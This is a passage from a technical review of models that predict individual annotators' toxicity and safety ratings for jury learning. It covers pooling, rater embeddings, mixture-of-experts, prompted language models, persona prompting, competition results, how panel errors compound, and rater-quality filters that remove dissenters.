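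For most raters that caution is justified. Averaged over all raters, pooling cuts the expected squared error of this estimate from 0.50 to 0.17. But for a rater whose true reaction is 1.5, it raises the error from 0.50 to 1.06. Pooling makes the estimate worse when a rater's true reaction is more than 1 point, or two standard deviations, from the average. If reactions follow a bell curve, pooling improves the estimate for about 95% of raters and worsens it for the other 5%, who may be the very people the developer wanted a jury for.

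Gordon and colleagues recognize this risk. They say that a model can borrow "too much" information, and that a recommender-like system may treat similar people as one and erase some individual and intersectional views. A developer could then wrongly believe that the jury represents those views.

Pooling toward a rater's demographic group instead of toward everyone helps some unusual raters and hurts others. Suppose religious raters react to these comments by 1.0 point on average, and the weight is still one third. The rater whose own labels show a reaction of 1.5 now gets a prediction of 1.17, which is much better than the prediction from pooling toward everyone. Another religious rater, whose two labels show no reaction at all, gets 0.67, because the model stereotypes that rater using the group's average. Xu and Jurgens, whose survey covers more than 110 works, conclude that the most successful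 models use partial pooling, but warn that pooling toward groups can understate the variation within them.

Neural networks rarely contain an explicit $\omega_j$. They pool indirectly, through shared layers, penalties and group information, so a developer can't look up how much of a juror's predicted vote came from that juror's own labels. The benefit of pooling can still be measured. *QuMAB* (2025) models the correlations between raters, so that raters with few labels stay consistent with patterns that others share. When its developers removed 40% of the labels, its performance dropped by 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for the best competing model.

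### Rater embeddings

A rater embedding is a learned list of numbers that represents how one rater tends to judge. Mokhberian and colleagues used such embeddings in a system called AART (Annotator-Aware Representations for Texts). Each rater's embedding $f(a_j)$ has the same length as the text's list of numbers $e(x_i)$, and AART adds the two:

$$g(x_i,a_j)=e(x_i)+f(a_j).$$

All raters share one output layer, which turns the sum into a label. Language models record word order in a similar way, by adding a vector for each word's position to the vector for the word.

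AART's training objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\sum_j\lVert f(a_j)\rVert_2+\alpha\sum_{j,j'}\mathcal L_C(j,j').$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ penalizes wrong predictions of individual labels. The $\lambda$ term penalizes long embeddings. A zero embedding leaves the text's numbers unchanged, so this penalty keeps a rater with few labels close to a generic rater, which gives AART partial pooling without the formula. The $\alpha$ term pulls together the embeddings of raters who gave the same text the same label and pushes apart the embeddings of raters who gave it different labels.

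On a small irony dataset, AART trained erratically without the $\alpha$ term. But the term requires raters who rated some of the same items, and in the toxicity dataset most pairs of raters have no items in common.

To see what the embeddings capture, Mokhberian and colleagues added 16 artificial raters to each dataset, eight who always voted with the majority and eight who always voted against it. The embeddings of the two groups were clearly separated, and those of real raters varied in a similar way. This suggests that the embeddings capture how often a rater dissents, but a developer composing a jury also needs to know on which subjects they dissent.

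Adding the vectors may limit how well a model can learn that. If the shared output layer is linear, with weights $W$, then $W(e+f)=We+Wf$, and the rater's part $Wf$ is the same for every text. The model can then only add a fixed offset for each rater, so it would predict that B is stricter than A about swearing too. A nonlinear layer avoids this. So does a 2023 design by Deng and colleagues, which calculates from each text how much weight to give the rater's embedding. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio, 2025) uses that design for comparison.

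### The model behind jury learning

Gordon and colleagues needed a model that could cope with thousands of raters who had few labels each. They adapted a Deep & Cross Network, a recommender architecture for data with many categories. It takes three inputs, which it joins end to end:

- the text's numbers from BERTweet, a language model pretrained on English tweets
- an embedding for the individual rater
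- embeddings for the rater's groups, such as gender, race and political affiliation

The "cross" layers multiply these inputs together, so they can represent, for instance, that a certain kind of rater reacts strongly to a certain kind of comment, as the products do in the two-rater example. Ordinary "deep" layers pick up less regular patterns, and a final layer outputs the predicted rating as one number.

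The group embeddings are trained on labels from every member of a group, and the rater's own embedding captures how that person differs from the groups. Each embedding has 32 entries, far fewer than the 768 in a head but still too many to estimate reliably from 20 labels, so for a typical rater the model has to rely on the group embeddings and the shared layers.

Gordon and colleagues first adapted BERTweet to toxicity using the large Jigsaw dataset. They then trained all the parts of the model together for two passes through the data, froze BERTweet, and trained the rest for eight more passes. They froze BERTweet because a pretrained text model starts to memorize its examples after a few passes, while the embeddings start from random numbers and need more passes.

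The model is trained to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual rating, so its best prediction is the average of the ratings a juror might give, weighted by their probability. If a juror would rate a comment 0 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%, the ideal output is 1.2. Gordon and colleagues use a cutoff of 1 to turn ratings into a yes or no, so the model counts this juror as finding the comment toxic, although "not toxic" is the more likely answer. A model that outputs a probability for each answer doesn't have this problem.

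### Models built around groups

Jury learning's model uses the same network for all raters. Xu and colleagues argue that such a network can't specialize in the judgment patterns of different groups. Their 2025 model, DEM-MoE, is a mixture of experts. It contains several smaller networks, called experts, and uses only two or three of them for each prediction.

The input $x$ again joins text, rater and demographic embeddings. A small "gate" scores the experts, $p=\text{softmax}(Wx+b)$, and picks the set $K$ of the two or three with the highest scores. Their outputs, weighted by those scores, form

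$$h=\sum_{k\in K}p_k f_k(x),$$

and a last layer turns $h$ into a rating. There are as many experts as demographic groups, but nobody assigns an expert to a group. The gate learns the assignment during training, with extra penalties that spread the work across experts and discourage them from learning the same thing. On a dataset about the politeness of emails, one expert came to specialize in women and people without a high school diploma.

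DEM-MoE works best when raters disagree a lot, when demographics predict their ratings, and when each demographic profile has many labels. The toxicity dataset meets these conditions, but DICES-350 doesn't because its demographic signal is weak. The model probably underfits there, meaning it fails to learn patterns that are in the data. This agrees with what Homan and colleagues found in the DICES data. Xu and colleagues caution that their model's outputs may reflect a group's general tendency more than any individual's preferences, especially for people in small or intersectional groups.

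A developer can also form the groups from the ratings themselves. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters who tend to agree and learns one set of predictions per cluster. It reports better results than majority voting or separate models for each rater, while using fewer resources. But because all members of a cluster get the same prediction, a developer who seats two of them on a jury counts that prediction twice.

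### A generated adapter for each rater

The designs so far mostly process the text in the same way for everyone and bring in the rater afterwards. Ignatev, Paperno and Poesio instead change the text model itself for each rater. A full copy per rater would be far too large, so they use low-rank adapters, which are small corrections to a model's weights. For a layer with weight matrix $W_l$, rater $j$ gets

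$$W'_{jl}=W_l+B_{jl}A_{jl},$$

where $A_{jl}$ and $B_{jl}$ are thin matrices. If $W_l$ is 768 by 768, it has about 590,000 entries, while the two thin matrices in the paper's setting would have 3,072 between them.

Even these add up over hundreds of raters and many layers. A second network, called a hypernetwork, therefore generates them from the identifiers of the rater and the layer:

$$(A_{jl},B_{jl})=H(j,l).$$

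Training adjusts only the hypernetwork $H$, which has 5.9 million trainable parameters. For the same dataset of 819 raters, a separate copy of the text model for each rater would require about 102 billion, and a separate adapter for each would require about 540 million. Because the original text model stays intact, a developer can still use it for users the hypernetwork doesn't cover.

With a higher learning rate or too little regularization, the model often learned to predict only the most common label. Training is also slow, at about 0.25 steps per second compared with four for an ordinary classifier. The model did better than AART on offensive tweets but worse on irony. Its main advantage is that the number of trainable parameters hardly grows with the number of raters.

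### Language models prompted with past labels

With a large language model, the developer can instead put some of a rater's past judgments into the prompt and ask for the next one, so the model needs no part specific to that rater. Sorensen and Choi (2025) used this approach in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* to win both tasks of the competition that Leonardelli and colleagues ran.

The prompt describes the task, gives the rater's demographics, lists items the rater has already labeled, along with those labels, and ends with the new item. A 3,000-token limit leaves room for about 16 examples on irony and 29 on sarcasm.

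Sorensen and Choi trained a 12-billion-parameter model to predict individual raters' judgments, first on more than 40 datasets with varied human answers and then on the competition data. They built each training example from one rater's judgments and penalized errors only on the answers, not on the text of the items. The model is therefore trained hundreds of times, with different raters, to infer a rater's habits from a few examples. It makes a prediction by calculating the probability of each permitted answer. Averaging these probabilities over an item's raters gives a soft label.

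They then removed parts of the system to see what mattered. With only one example of the rater's past judgments in the prompt instead of many, results got worse in all eight comparisons, significantly in seven. Leaving out the demographics made little difference. In the paraphrase task, the prompt also contained the rater's identifier, so the model could have relied on information about the rater stored during training. But removing the examples nearly doubled the error, so the model had evidently learned how to use a rater's examples and had stored little about the rater.

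Conventional training can work better when each rater has more labels. Two of the competition's datasets had only four raters, with 350 to 400 training labels each. A small BERT-based model predicted individual raters' judgments better than Opt-ICL did on these datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues explain that this model treats every pair of text and rater as a separate training example. Opt-ICL did best on the two datasets with hundreds of raters.

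Predicting labels with these prompts is slow. The 18,693 irony labels took 23.5 hours on one high-end processor, or about 4.5 seconds per label, so a jury of 12 would take almost a minute per comment. Sorensen and Choi say their code was not well optimized, and reusing the fixed part of each juror's prompt would save time. The length limit also leaves most of the training data unused, since the irony raters had about 120 training labels each on average and the prompt held 16 of them.

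*DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing ten examples per rater when the prompt doesn't have room for all of them, using commercial and open models without further training. The first looks for past items similar to the new one. It scores each candidate by 0.7 times its similarity to the new item minus 0.3 times its similarity to the closest example already in the prompt, which avoids near-duplicates. The second ignores the new item and picks examples that preserve the rater's usual mix of labels. Choosing by similarity worked better on the irony dataset, which has only two labels. On the other datasets, preserving the mix of labels tended to improve the soft labels without clearly improving the predictions for individual raters.

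The models were good at copying how someone uses a rating scale. One rater in the paraphrase data often answered 0, and the models often predicted 0 for that rater but never for two others who rarely used it. The models were worse at anticipating disagreement. Ignatev, Li and colleagues report that they often predict that everyone will agree on items that look straightforward. Their example is an exchange in which a person reminisces about old Indian coins and gets the reply "How old are you?", which more than half of the raters called ironic.

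Wrongly predicting that all jurors agree is a serious fault in a jury model, because the verdict then doesn't depend on the jury's composition and the developer may conclude that nobody would object. The models in this test date from 2024, and current ones may do better. Average accuracy alone wouldn't show whether they do, since a model can be right about most jurors while missing every dissenter.

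### Adding a rater who was not in the data

Jury learning avoids the problem of new raters by drawing jurors only from the pool. A developer who finds the pool too narrow has to extend it, and the work required depends on the design.

| Design | What represents a rater | What a new rater requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | an output layer | many labels and a newly trained head |
| AART | an embedding | some labels and a newly trained embedding |
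| Jury learning, DEM-MoE | an embedding plus group embeddings | demographics for a rough prediction, labels for a personal one |
| Agreement clusters | membership of a cluster | enough labels to find the right cluster |
| Generated adapters | an identifier | labels and further training, or a similar known rater as a stand-in |
| Prompted language model | past labels in the prompt | a few labels and no training |

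The prompted language model has a practical advantage here, because a new juror could be available after judging about a dozen items. The choice of items also matters, since labels on texts that everyone judges alike do little to distinguish one person from another. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) recounts a 2021 experiment in which even a few of a person's labels on highly controversial texts were enough to beat a general model significantly.

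If a new rater has no labels, every design has to fall back on demographics or on a generic rater. Both leave out individual differences, which *Who and What?* concludes may explain more of the variation in labels for certain items than the characteristics of the raters or the items do. The prediction for a juror known only by age, gender and politics is then little more than the model's average for people of that description.

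## How accurate the predictions are, and what they rest on

Gordon and colleagues tested their model on 5,000 comments that it hadn't seen in training, with 24,545 ratings from 11,262 raters. They measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the predicted and the actual rating, in points on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4. For comparison, they trained a standard classifier on merged labels. It makes one prediction per comment for all raters, and its MAE was 0.90. A version of the jury learning model that used each rater's demographic groups but not the rater's identity had an MAE of 0.81. The full model, which used both, had an MAE of 0.61.

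| Raters | Number in the test | MAE, blind classifier | MAE, jury learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11,262 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 9,087 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1,774 | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 817 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 424 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Men | 6,077 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Women | 6,985 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

The blind classifier's error was 35% higher for Black raters than for Asian raters. Jury learning cut that difference to 5%. The gain was also larger on the juries that content moderators composed in another part of the study. The error for individual jurors there fell from 1.05 to 0.62. The moderators evidently chose many people whom the blind classifier predicts badly.

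Group information accounts for 0.09 points of the total improvement, and rater identity for the other 0.20. Most of the raters in the test set also appeared in the training data. The test set holds less than 5% of the comments, so a rater who judged 20 comments would typically have 19 of them outside it.

The test included no version of the model with rater identity but without groups, so the results don't show whether demographics add anything once the model has a person's past labels. It also included no version with only an offset for each rater, so the results don't show whether the model captures more than each rater's strictness, and 20 labels are enough to estimate strictness but not much else. This matters for juries because if jurors differed only in strictness, every possible jury would rank comments from least to most toxic in the same order, and changing the composition would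 only move the cutoff.

### Group averages and individual raters

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) compared a model that uses only each rater's individual identity with one that also uses their demographic groups, a comparison missing from the jury learning paper. They took 111,780 ratings by 5,002 raters from the same toxicity dataset and counted ratings of 2 or more as toxic. Their baseline had a separate output head for each rater. They then added a layer for each demographic group between the shared text model and the heads, so that all women's labels, for example, helped train one layer. As a control, they shuffled the raters among the groups while keeping the group sizes roughly the same. If the real groups add useful information, the model that uses them should predict better than both the baseline and the shuffled version.

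Using raters' real gender groups did not meaningfully improve the predictions. The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the two answers so that the rarer answer counts as much as the common one (1 is perfect). For women, the baseline scored 0.622, the model with real gender groups 0.623 and the shuffled version 0.624. For men, the scores in the same order were 0.680, 0.677 and 0.676. Always answering "toxic" would score about 0.41. Results were similar for age, education and sexual orientation, with no statistically significant differences, and for most groups the shuffled version had the highest average.

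The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. White raters may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but you can't infer from this how a particular White rater will judge it. Orlikowski and colleagues use the idea to explain how their result can be consistent with the many studies that find group differences.

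A difference between groups can be easy to detect but barely help predict individual raters' judgments. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.3 points in their average ratings, while the members of each group differ among themselves with a standard deviation of 1 point. A survey of 1,000 raters from each group would almost certainly find the difference, which is more than six standard errors. But using the group average to predict each rater's level reduces the typical error only from 1.01 points to 1.00. A random member of the stricter group would be stricter than a random member of the other group 58% of the time, close to the 57% for Black and White raters in the DIVE image data.

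The 2023 result is not conclusive, for three reasons. Orlikowski and colleagues tested one attribute at a time, which can't represent what is specific to a combination, such as older Black women. The comments they used also covered many topics, and group differences may be larger when a comment attacks the group in question. The demographic data may also be unreliable. The counts of men and women in the jury learning test add up to 13,062, but there were only 11,262 raters. This is probably because the dataset records demographics with every rating, and Orlikowski and colleagues found that some raters had conflicting entries. Such errors make group information look less useful than it is.

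The separate heads are another weakness. In this experiment each head had 1,538 weights and an average of about 17 training labels. Vitsakis, Parekh and colleagues (2023), in *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di*, compared the same design with an ordinary single-output model on four datasets, using a penalty for wrongly predicting how an item's ratings are spread. The separate heads did worse on all four. On a dataset with more than 800 raters, their penalty was 1.28, against 0.61 for the single output. On Arabic tweets that the same three raters had all judged for misogyny, it was 1.89, against 1.77. Vitsakis and colleagues had expected the design to do well on these tweets because the raters described themselves as a moderate woman, a liberal woman and a conservative man. The researchers suspect that 657 training tweets were too few.

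### Results that favor demographics

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* blames the separate heads for the 2023 result and reports the opposite finding on the same toxicity data. Its model combines eight attributes, including politics, income and the importance of religion, and learns which combinations go with similar judgments. It reached an F1 of 0.645 in predicting individual labels, compared with 0.543 for separate heads and 0.486 for a model trained on majority labels. On a hate speech dataset, it scored 0.725 against 0.608 for the heads. (These scores aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, because the samples and the cutoff for "toxic" differ.)

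This comparison used a suitable model for demographics but an unsuitable one for identity. A profile of eight attributes can also nearly identify a rater. The experiment used different texts for training and testing, but it did not separate the raters. The published counts imply that 2,262 of the 2,263 raters in the hate speech test, and about two thirds of those in the toxicity test, also appeared in training. The model could therefore have learned how particular raters judge and used their profiles to identify them.

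The same doubt applies to *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023), which also used the toxicity data. Fleisig et al. put a description of the rater, in ordinary sentences, before each comment and trained a language model to predict the rating. The description could include the rater's demographics, answers to a short survey about their experiences online, or both. The survey asked, for instance, whether they had been a target of toxic content.

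| Information added to the comment | MAE for individual ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and identifier | 0.74 |

Here identifiers made the predictions worse, which seems to contradict jury learning. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a language model makes better use of a description in words than of an arbitrary number. Their data also lacked true identifiers, so they gave a number to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one rater. The full description therefore usually identified a single person, and some of the improvement to 0.69 may come from recognizing individual raters.

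A few survey questions about online experience predicted ratings as well as race, gender, sexual orientation and other demographic traits did, and they are less intrusive. But a developer who wants to reserve jury seats for a group still needs to know which raters belong to it.

### Profiles that work as names

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tried to separate the two explanations. They combined five datasets on the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety (DICES-350) and sentiment of texts, with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 raters. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open language model released in 2024, with four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an identifier for the rater; and the text with both. They trained each version 30 times from different random starting points to detect small differences.

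For raters who appeared in training, demographics improved the predictions on all five tasks. The identifier improved them much more, and adding demographics to the identifier did not substantially improve them further. A smaller test with another language model, on two of the tasks, showed the same pattern. Identifiers can evidently work in a language model, so the contrary result of Fleisig and colleagues is probably due to their data or setup.

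The researchers then asked why demographics improved the predictions. They compared raters whose combination of the four attributes was unique with raters who shared a common combination. In the DICES data, for example, six raters were millennial Asian men with a college degree, while many other profiles had only one rater. The gains were largest for the unique profiles, and there was no consistent gain for the common ones. The model was using the profile to identify individual raters. If it had learned how people with a given profile tend to judge, the common profiles should have benefited as well, since they had more data behind them.

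Orlikowski and colleagues mention another possible reading, that people with rare combinations of attributes may have had experiences that shape their judgments more strongly. If so, demographics would matter most for those people.

The results for new raters make this less likely. When the researchers kept some raters out of training, adding any of the extra information to the text made at most a negligible difference. A demographic profile should help with a new rater if the model has learned anything general about people with that profile, though an identifier can't. However, other raters' judgments of the same texts could appear in training, so the text alone was already a good guide. The study also left out politics and religion, which the jury learning model uses, and all its raters lived in the US.

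This is fairly good news for a jury drawn from the pool, because the jurors are known people and the predictions rest mostly on their own labels. Identity also helped most on contested texts, which are the ones where a jury's composition can change the verdict. The fine-tuned models came much closer to the real spread of ratings on those texts, and differed little on texts where most raters agreed.

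On this evidence, when a juror has a profile but no labels of their own, the model predicts their judgments hardly better than it would with no information about them. A developer is therefore unlikely to fill a gap in the pool by describing the missing people.

### Giving a language model a persona

Persona prompting uses no rater data. The developer tells a large language model to answer as a person of a certain age, gender, race and education, and treats the answer as that person's judgment. The method is cheap and could supply a juror of any description.

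In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues also tested this with instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3. With the smaller model, adding a persona mostly made no difference or made the predictions slightly worse, except on politeness, where macro F1 rose by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. With a model almost nine times as large, personas slightly improved predictions on intimacy, politeness and sentiment but worsened them on safety and offensiveness, the two tasks closest to content moderation. Small changes in wording also mattered, and a list of attributes worked less well than full sentences.

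These models are old, and newer ones may be better at the task, but published research gives little reason to rely on that. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that earlier studies found mixed and sometimes negative effects from demographic prompting, depending on the prompt. It also notes that demographics predict a rater's judgments less well than the rater's own past labels or values do. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more attributes can lower agreement with human raters. It also describes a study in which models agreed most with White raters on politeness and offensiveness, and demographic cues rarely brought them closer to other raters.

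*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. Imitating individuals requires reproducing the whole spread of judgments within a group, while estimating the group's average is much easier, and a language model might do it well. But even a perfect estimate of the average would make a poor jury. If 60% of a group would call a reply safe, twelve copies of the same persona would all vote "safe", and the dissent that an annotator-level model is supposed to preserve would again be lost.

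### The 2025 competition

The competition run by Leonardelli and colleagues, LeWiDi-2025, allows a comparison of many systems on the same data. Its Task B asked for the labels of individual raters. The organizers set two deliberately simple baselines: random guessing, and always giving the label that is commonest in the training data. In the table, the error for irony and inference is the share of wrong labels, and for sarcasm and paraphrase it is the average distance from the right answer as a fraction of the scale. (Inference here means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.)

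| Dataset | Raters | Random guess | Commonest label | Best system | Reduction from commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 0.499 | 0.316 | 0.289 | 9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.352 | 0.239 | 0.156 | 35% |
| Inference | 4 | 0.497 | 0.345 | 0.124 | 64% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 0.367 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 78% |

On the irony data, always giving the most common label is right about 68% of the time (an error of about 0.32). The best system, Opt-ICL, was right only about 71% of the time, which should worry anyone planning a jury. No other system did significantly better than the baseline, and one had an error of 0.414. The choice of language model also made a large difference. Ignatev and colleagues, who came second, got an error of about 0.30 with GPT-4o when they showed it ten of each rater's past labels. With the same method, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B had errors between 0.375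 and 0.40, which is worse than the baseline. The team blames poor support for some of the nine languages in the data.

Opt-ICL did much better on sarcasm, which also had hundreds of raters. It cut the baseline's error by about a third, similar to the improvement in the jury learning test. But this baseline is easy to beat because it always predicts the most common label in the whole dataset. A baseline that predicted each rater's own most common label would be harder to beat, and would show how much of the improvement comes from knowing which label each rater usually gives.

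The strong results for inference and paraphrase come from an unusual setup. The same four people labeled nearly everything, each test set had only 50 items, and the raters also wrote explanations for their labels. The three leading systems all used explanations. A platform that collects toxicity ratings from thousands of people has nothing similar.

Unlike the winners, the fourth-placed team found that demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity, helped its smaller model. Another team found that information about raters helped most on the datasets with few raters. This is consistent with the explanation that profiles help by identifying individual raters, since almost any description is enough to identify one of only four people. The competition can't confirm that explanation, because every rater in the test data had also appeared in training.

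### Clusters of raters who agree

If demographic groups are a poor guide to individuals, grouping raters by their ratings might work better. *Beyond Majority Voting* tested this on 40 sentiment, emotion and hate speech datasets in 18 languages. Clustering was possible in 15 of the datasets, and the others had too few raters.

In 11 of the 15 datasets, combining one model per cluster of raters gave a higher macro F1 than combining one model per rater. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, for example, the score rose from 24.0 to 51.4 out of 100. Eleven people had labeled that dataset, with 7,982 labels from one rater and 676 from another. Grouping them into three clusters gave each model more labels to learn from, although the smallest cluster had only 1,266. Clustering also beat a model trained on majority labels in 11 of the 15.

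However, the study scored all its models against the majority label, so it supports clustering only as a way to predict the majority's answer. It doesn't show whether the clusters predict their members' own answers any better, because a model could do well on this test while getting every dissenter wrong. Before choosing jurors from such clusters, a developer would have to score the predictions against each rater's own labels.

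### Why a panel's error is smaller

A jury's verdict depends on many predictions, and some of their errors cancel out. A small subset of the toxicity comments has ten ratings instead of the usual five. Gordon and colleagues treated each of these comments' ten raters as a jury and compared the average of their predicted ratings with the average of their real ones. Across 550 juries, the MAE was 0.27, less than half the error for individual raters. The blind classifier's MAE on the juries was 0.41.

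A small panel error, such as jury learning's 0.27, doesn't by itself show that a model can tell the panel's members apart. The blind classifier makes the same prediction for all ten raters, yet its error also fell by more than half, from 0.90 for individuals to 0.41 for panels. Some raters were stricter than it predicted and others more lenient, and the differences canceled out. Jury learning's error is about one third lower than the blind classifier's for panels, as it is for individuals.

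How much averaging helps depends on whether the errors are related. Suppose the error for each juror has variance $s^2$, and the errors for any two jurors have correlation $r$. The variance of the sum of $n$ errors consists of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$ each. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance for the average:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

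With $s=0.8$ and twelve jurors, the standard deviation of the panel's error is 0.23 if the errors are independent, but 0.41 if they have a correlation of only $r=0.2$. Twelve such jurors reduce the error only as much as about four independent ones would. Adding jurors soon helps very little, because the standard deviation can't fall below $s\sqrt{r}$, which is 0.36 here.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how correlated the errors were in the jury learning test. If they had been independent, the MAE would have fallen from 0.61 to about 0.19 for ten raters. The actual MAE was 0.27, which implies a correlation of about 0.1 if the comments with ten ratings are otherwise typical.

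The errors are correlated because a model that misses a joke or doesn't recognize a slur will be wrong about most jurors in the same direction. Jurors from the same group also share a group embedding, so an error in that embedding affects all of them. Each of the 550 panels consisted of whoever happened to rate the comment. A jury with many seats for one group could easily have more strongly correlated errors than those panels, and the 0.27 would then be too optimistic.

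### When everyone in a group is mispredicted the same way

The formula describes errors that average out to zero over many comments. It doesn't cover a constant error, such as predicting all members of a group as too lenient. If the model's predictions for a group are too low by $b$ points, and the group has $k$ of the jury's $n$ seats, the average rating is too low by

$$\frac{k}{n}\,b.$$

Drawing more jurors from the group doesn't reduce this error. Partial pooling can easily produce it when the group is small and unusual.

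Suppose the model underestimates Hispanic raters by 0.6 points. They made up less than 4% of the raters in the jury learning test, so on a panel with the same share, the error would lower the average by about 0.02 points, too little to notice. If a developer gives Hispanic raters six of twelve seats because the platform serves a Hispanic community, the same error lowers the average by 0.3 points. If the real jurors would have averaged 1.2, the predicted average is 0.9, which falls below the cutoff of 1, and the comment counts as harmless. The error matters more as the group gets more seats, and giving small groups more seats is one of the main reasons to use a jury.

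The errors by group in the first table can't rule this out, because absolute errors don't show whether predictions were too high or too low. The MAE for Hispanic raters was 0.57. The prediction for a jury of twelve Hispanic raters would be off by about 0.16 points on average if these errors are independent and evenly split between too high and too low, but by 0.57 if they all go in the same direction.

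Gordon and colleagues draw many juries with the same composition and use the median result, which protects the verdict against bad predictions for a few jurors. They concede that this works less well against errors that affect most or all jurors. Their system also reports the percentage of juries that agreed. If the juries are all wrong in the same way, that percentage could be very high, and the developer would take it as a sign of certainty.

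A developer can check for such errors by averaging the predicted rating minus the actual rating for each group, keeping the plus or minus sign. This doesn't take much data. The jury learning test included only 54 conservative Hispanic men, with perhaps 120 ratings among them, but the standard error of their average difference would still be about 0.1 points or less, small enough to reveal a shared error of 0.3 points.

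## Separating a rater's view from a rater's error

Suppose a rater clicks "safe" on all 350 DICES conversations to finish quickly. An annotator-level model will predict this person's answers almost perfectly, because they never change. The rater with the lowest prediction error may therefore be the one whose judgments are least useful. Similarly, if a rater misreads the instructions in the same way every time, the model learns the misreading as readily as it would learn a sincere opinion, and a jury that includes this rater counts the error as a vote.

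A rater's habits in using a scale can do the same. A rater might treat 2 as the neutral middle of the toxicity scale and give it to ordinary comments. Because jury learning's cutoff is 1, that rater would vote "toxic" on almost everything without finding any of it offensive.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing the causes of disagreement that comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and keeping disagreement that comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. But the recorded label can be the same in both cases. Xu and Jurgens separate systematic from random variation, since a model can learn only the systematic part. But a consistent misreading is also systematic, so this distinction doesn't settle whether a label reflects a rater's view or an error.

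### Who the DICES filter removed

Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 DICES-350 raters for low-quality work. They looked for people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. To check speed, they counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time of 120 seconds. They then picked out the outliers by hand.

Some filter was clearly necessary, because juries of 12 drawn at random from all 123 raters would contain nearly two flagged raters on average, and 88% of juries would contain at least one. But the filter affected some groups more than others.

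| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

If men and women had been equally likely to fail the check, a gap this large between them would occur less than 3% of the time. The men may have rushed more, or they may have worked quickly without being careless, since many of the conversations were harmless banter and some people read fast. Whatever the reason, the check cut the pool of men from 61 to 47 before anyone chose a jury's composition, so a developer who reserves seats for men has fewer people to draw from. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that telling sincere beliefs apart from rater error and poor task design needs more work.

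The released data still include the 19 flagged raters, so other developers can reverse the decision. Few datasets allow this. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation*, a study of spam filters, and found only two that kept both individual ratings and the answers of known spammers: DICES-350 and a survey of 207 crowd workers.

### Filters that mistake dissent for carelessness

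Fleisig and colleagues tested three common methods that score raters by their labels alone. On the survey, none classified raters more accurately than treating everyone as genuine. On DICES, two did slightly better than that, and worked best when they removed only 2 to 4% of raters, or about three to five people. When the methods removed more, they often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing less than 5% of raters.

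Most of the known spammers answered much like everyone else. Those who stood out varied their answers unusually little, whereas many filters look for random answers. On DICES, the finding about low variation is partly circular, because raters could be flagged for giving the same label throughout.

One of the tested methods, MACE, shows why dissenters are at risk. It belongs to the latent-truth family that began with Dawid and Skene. If $t_i$ is the true label of item $i$, the probability that rater $j$ gives the label $y$ is

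$$P(y_{ij}=y)=c_j\,[y=t_i]+(1-c_j)\,s_j(y).$$

The bracket equals 1 if $y$ is the true label and 0 otherwise. The rater's competence is $c_j$, and $s_j(y)$ is how often the rater gives the label $y$ when not trying. A rater who sincerely rejects the common view on 40% of items gets a low $c_j$, as does a rater who didn't read the items.

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) replaces $t_i$ with a separate true label for each group of raters. The paper simulates 150 raters, a fifth of them in a minority group whose opinions differ from the majority's on some items. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the raters' real competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. However, everyone in a simulated group held the same opinion, as the model assumes. The weak predictive value of demographics suggests that real groups are much less uniform, and NUTMEG would still treat a lone dissenter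 within a group as careless.

### Raters who contradict themselves

*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) warns that reliability scores can push aside unusual but internally consistent views. This suggests comparing raters' answers with their own earlier answers instead of with other raters' answers. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 raters label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. The raters repeated their earlier answer only 74.2% of the time overall, and 74.4% of the time on offensive language.

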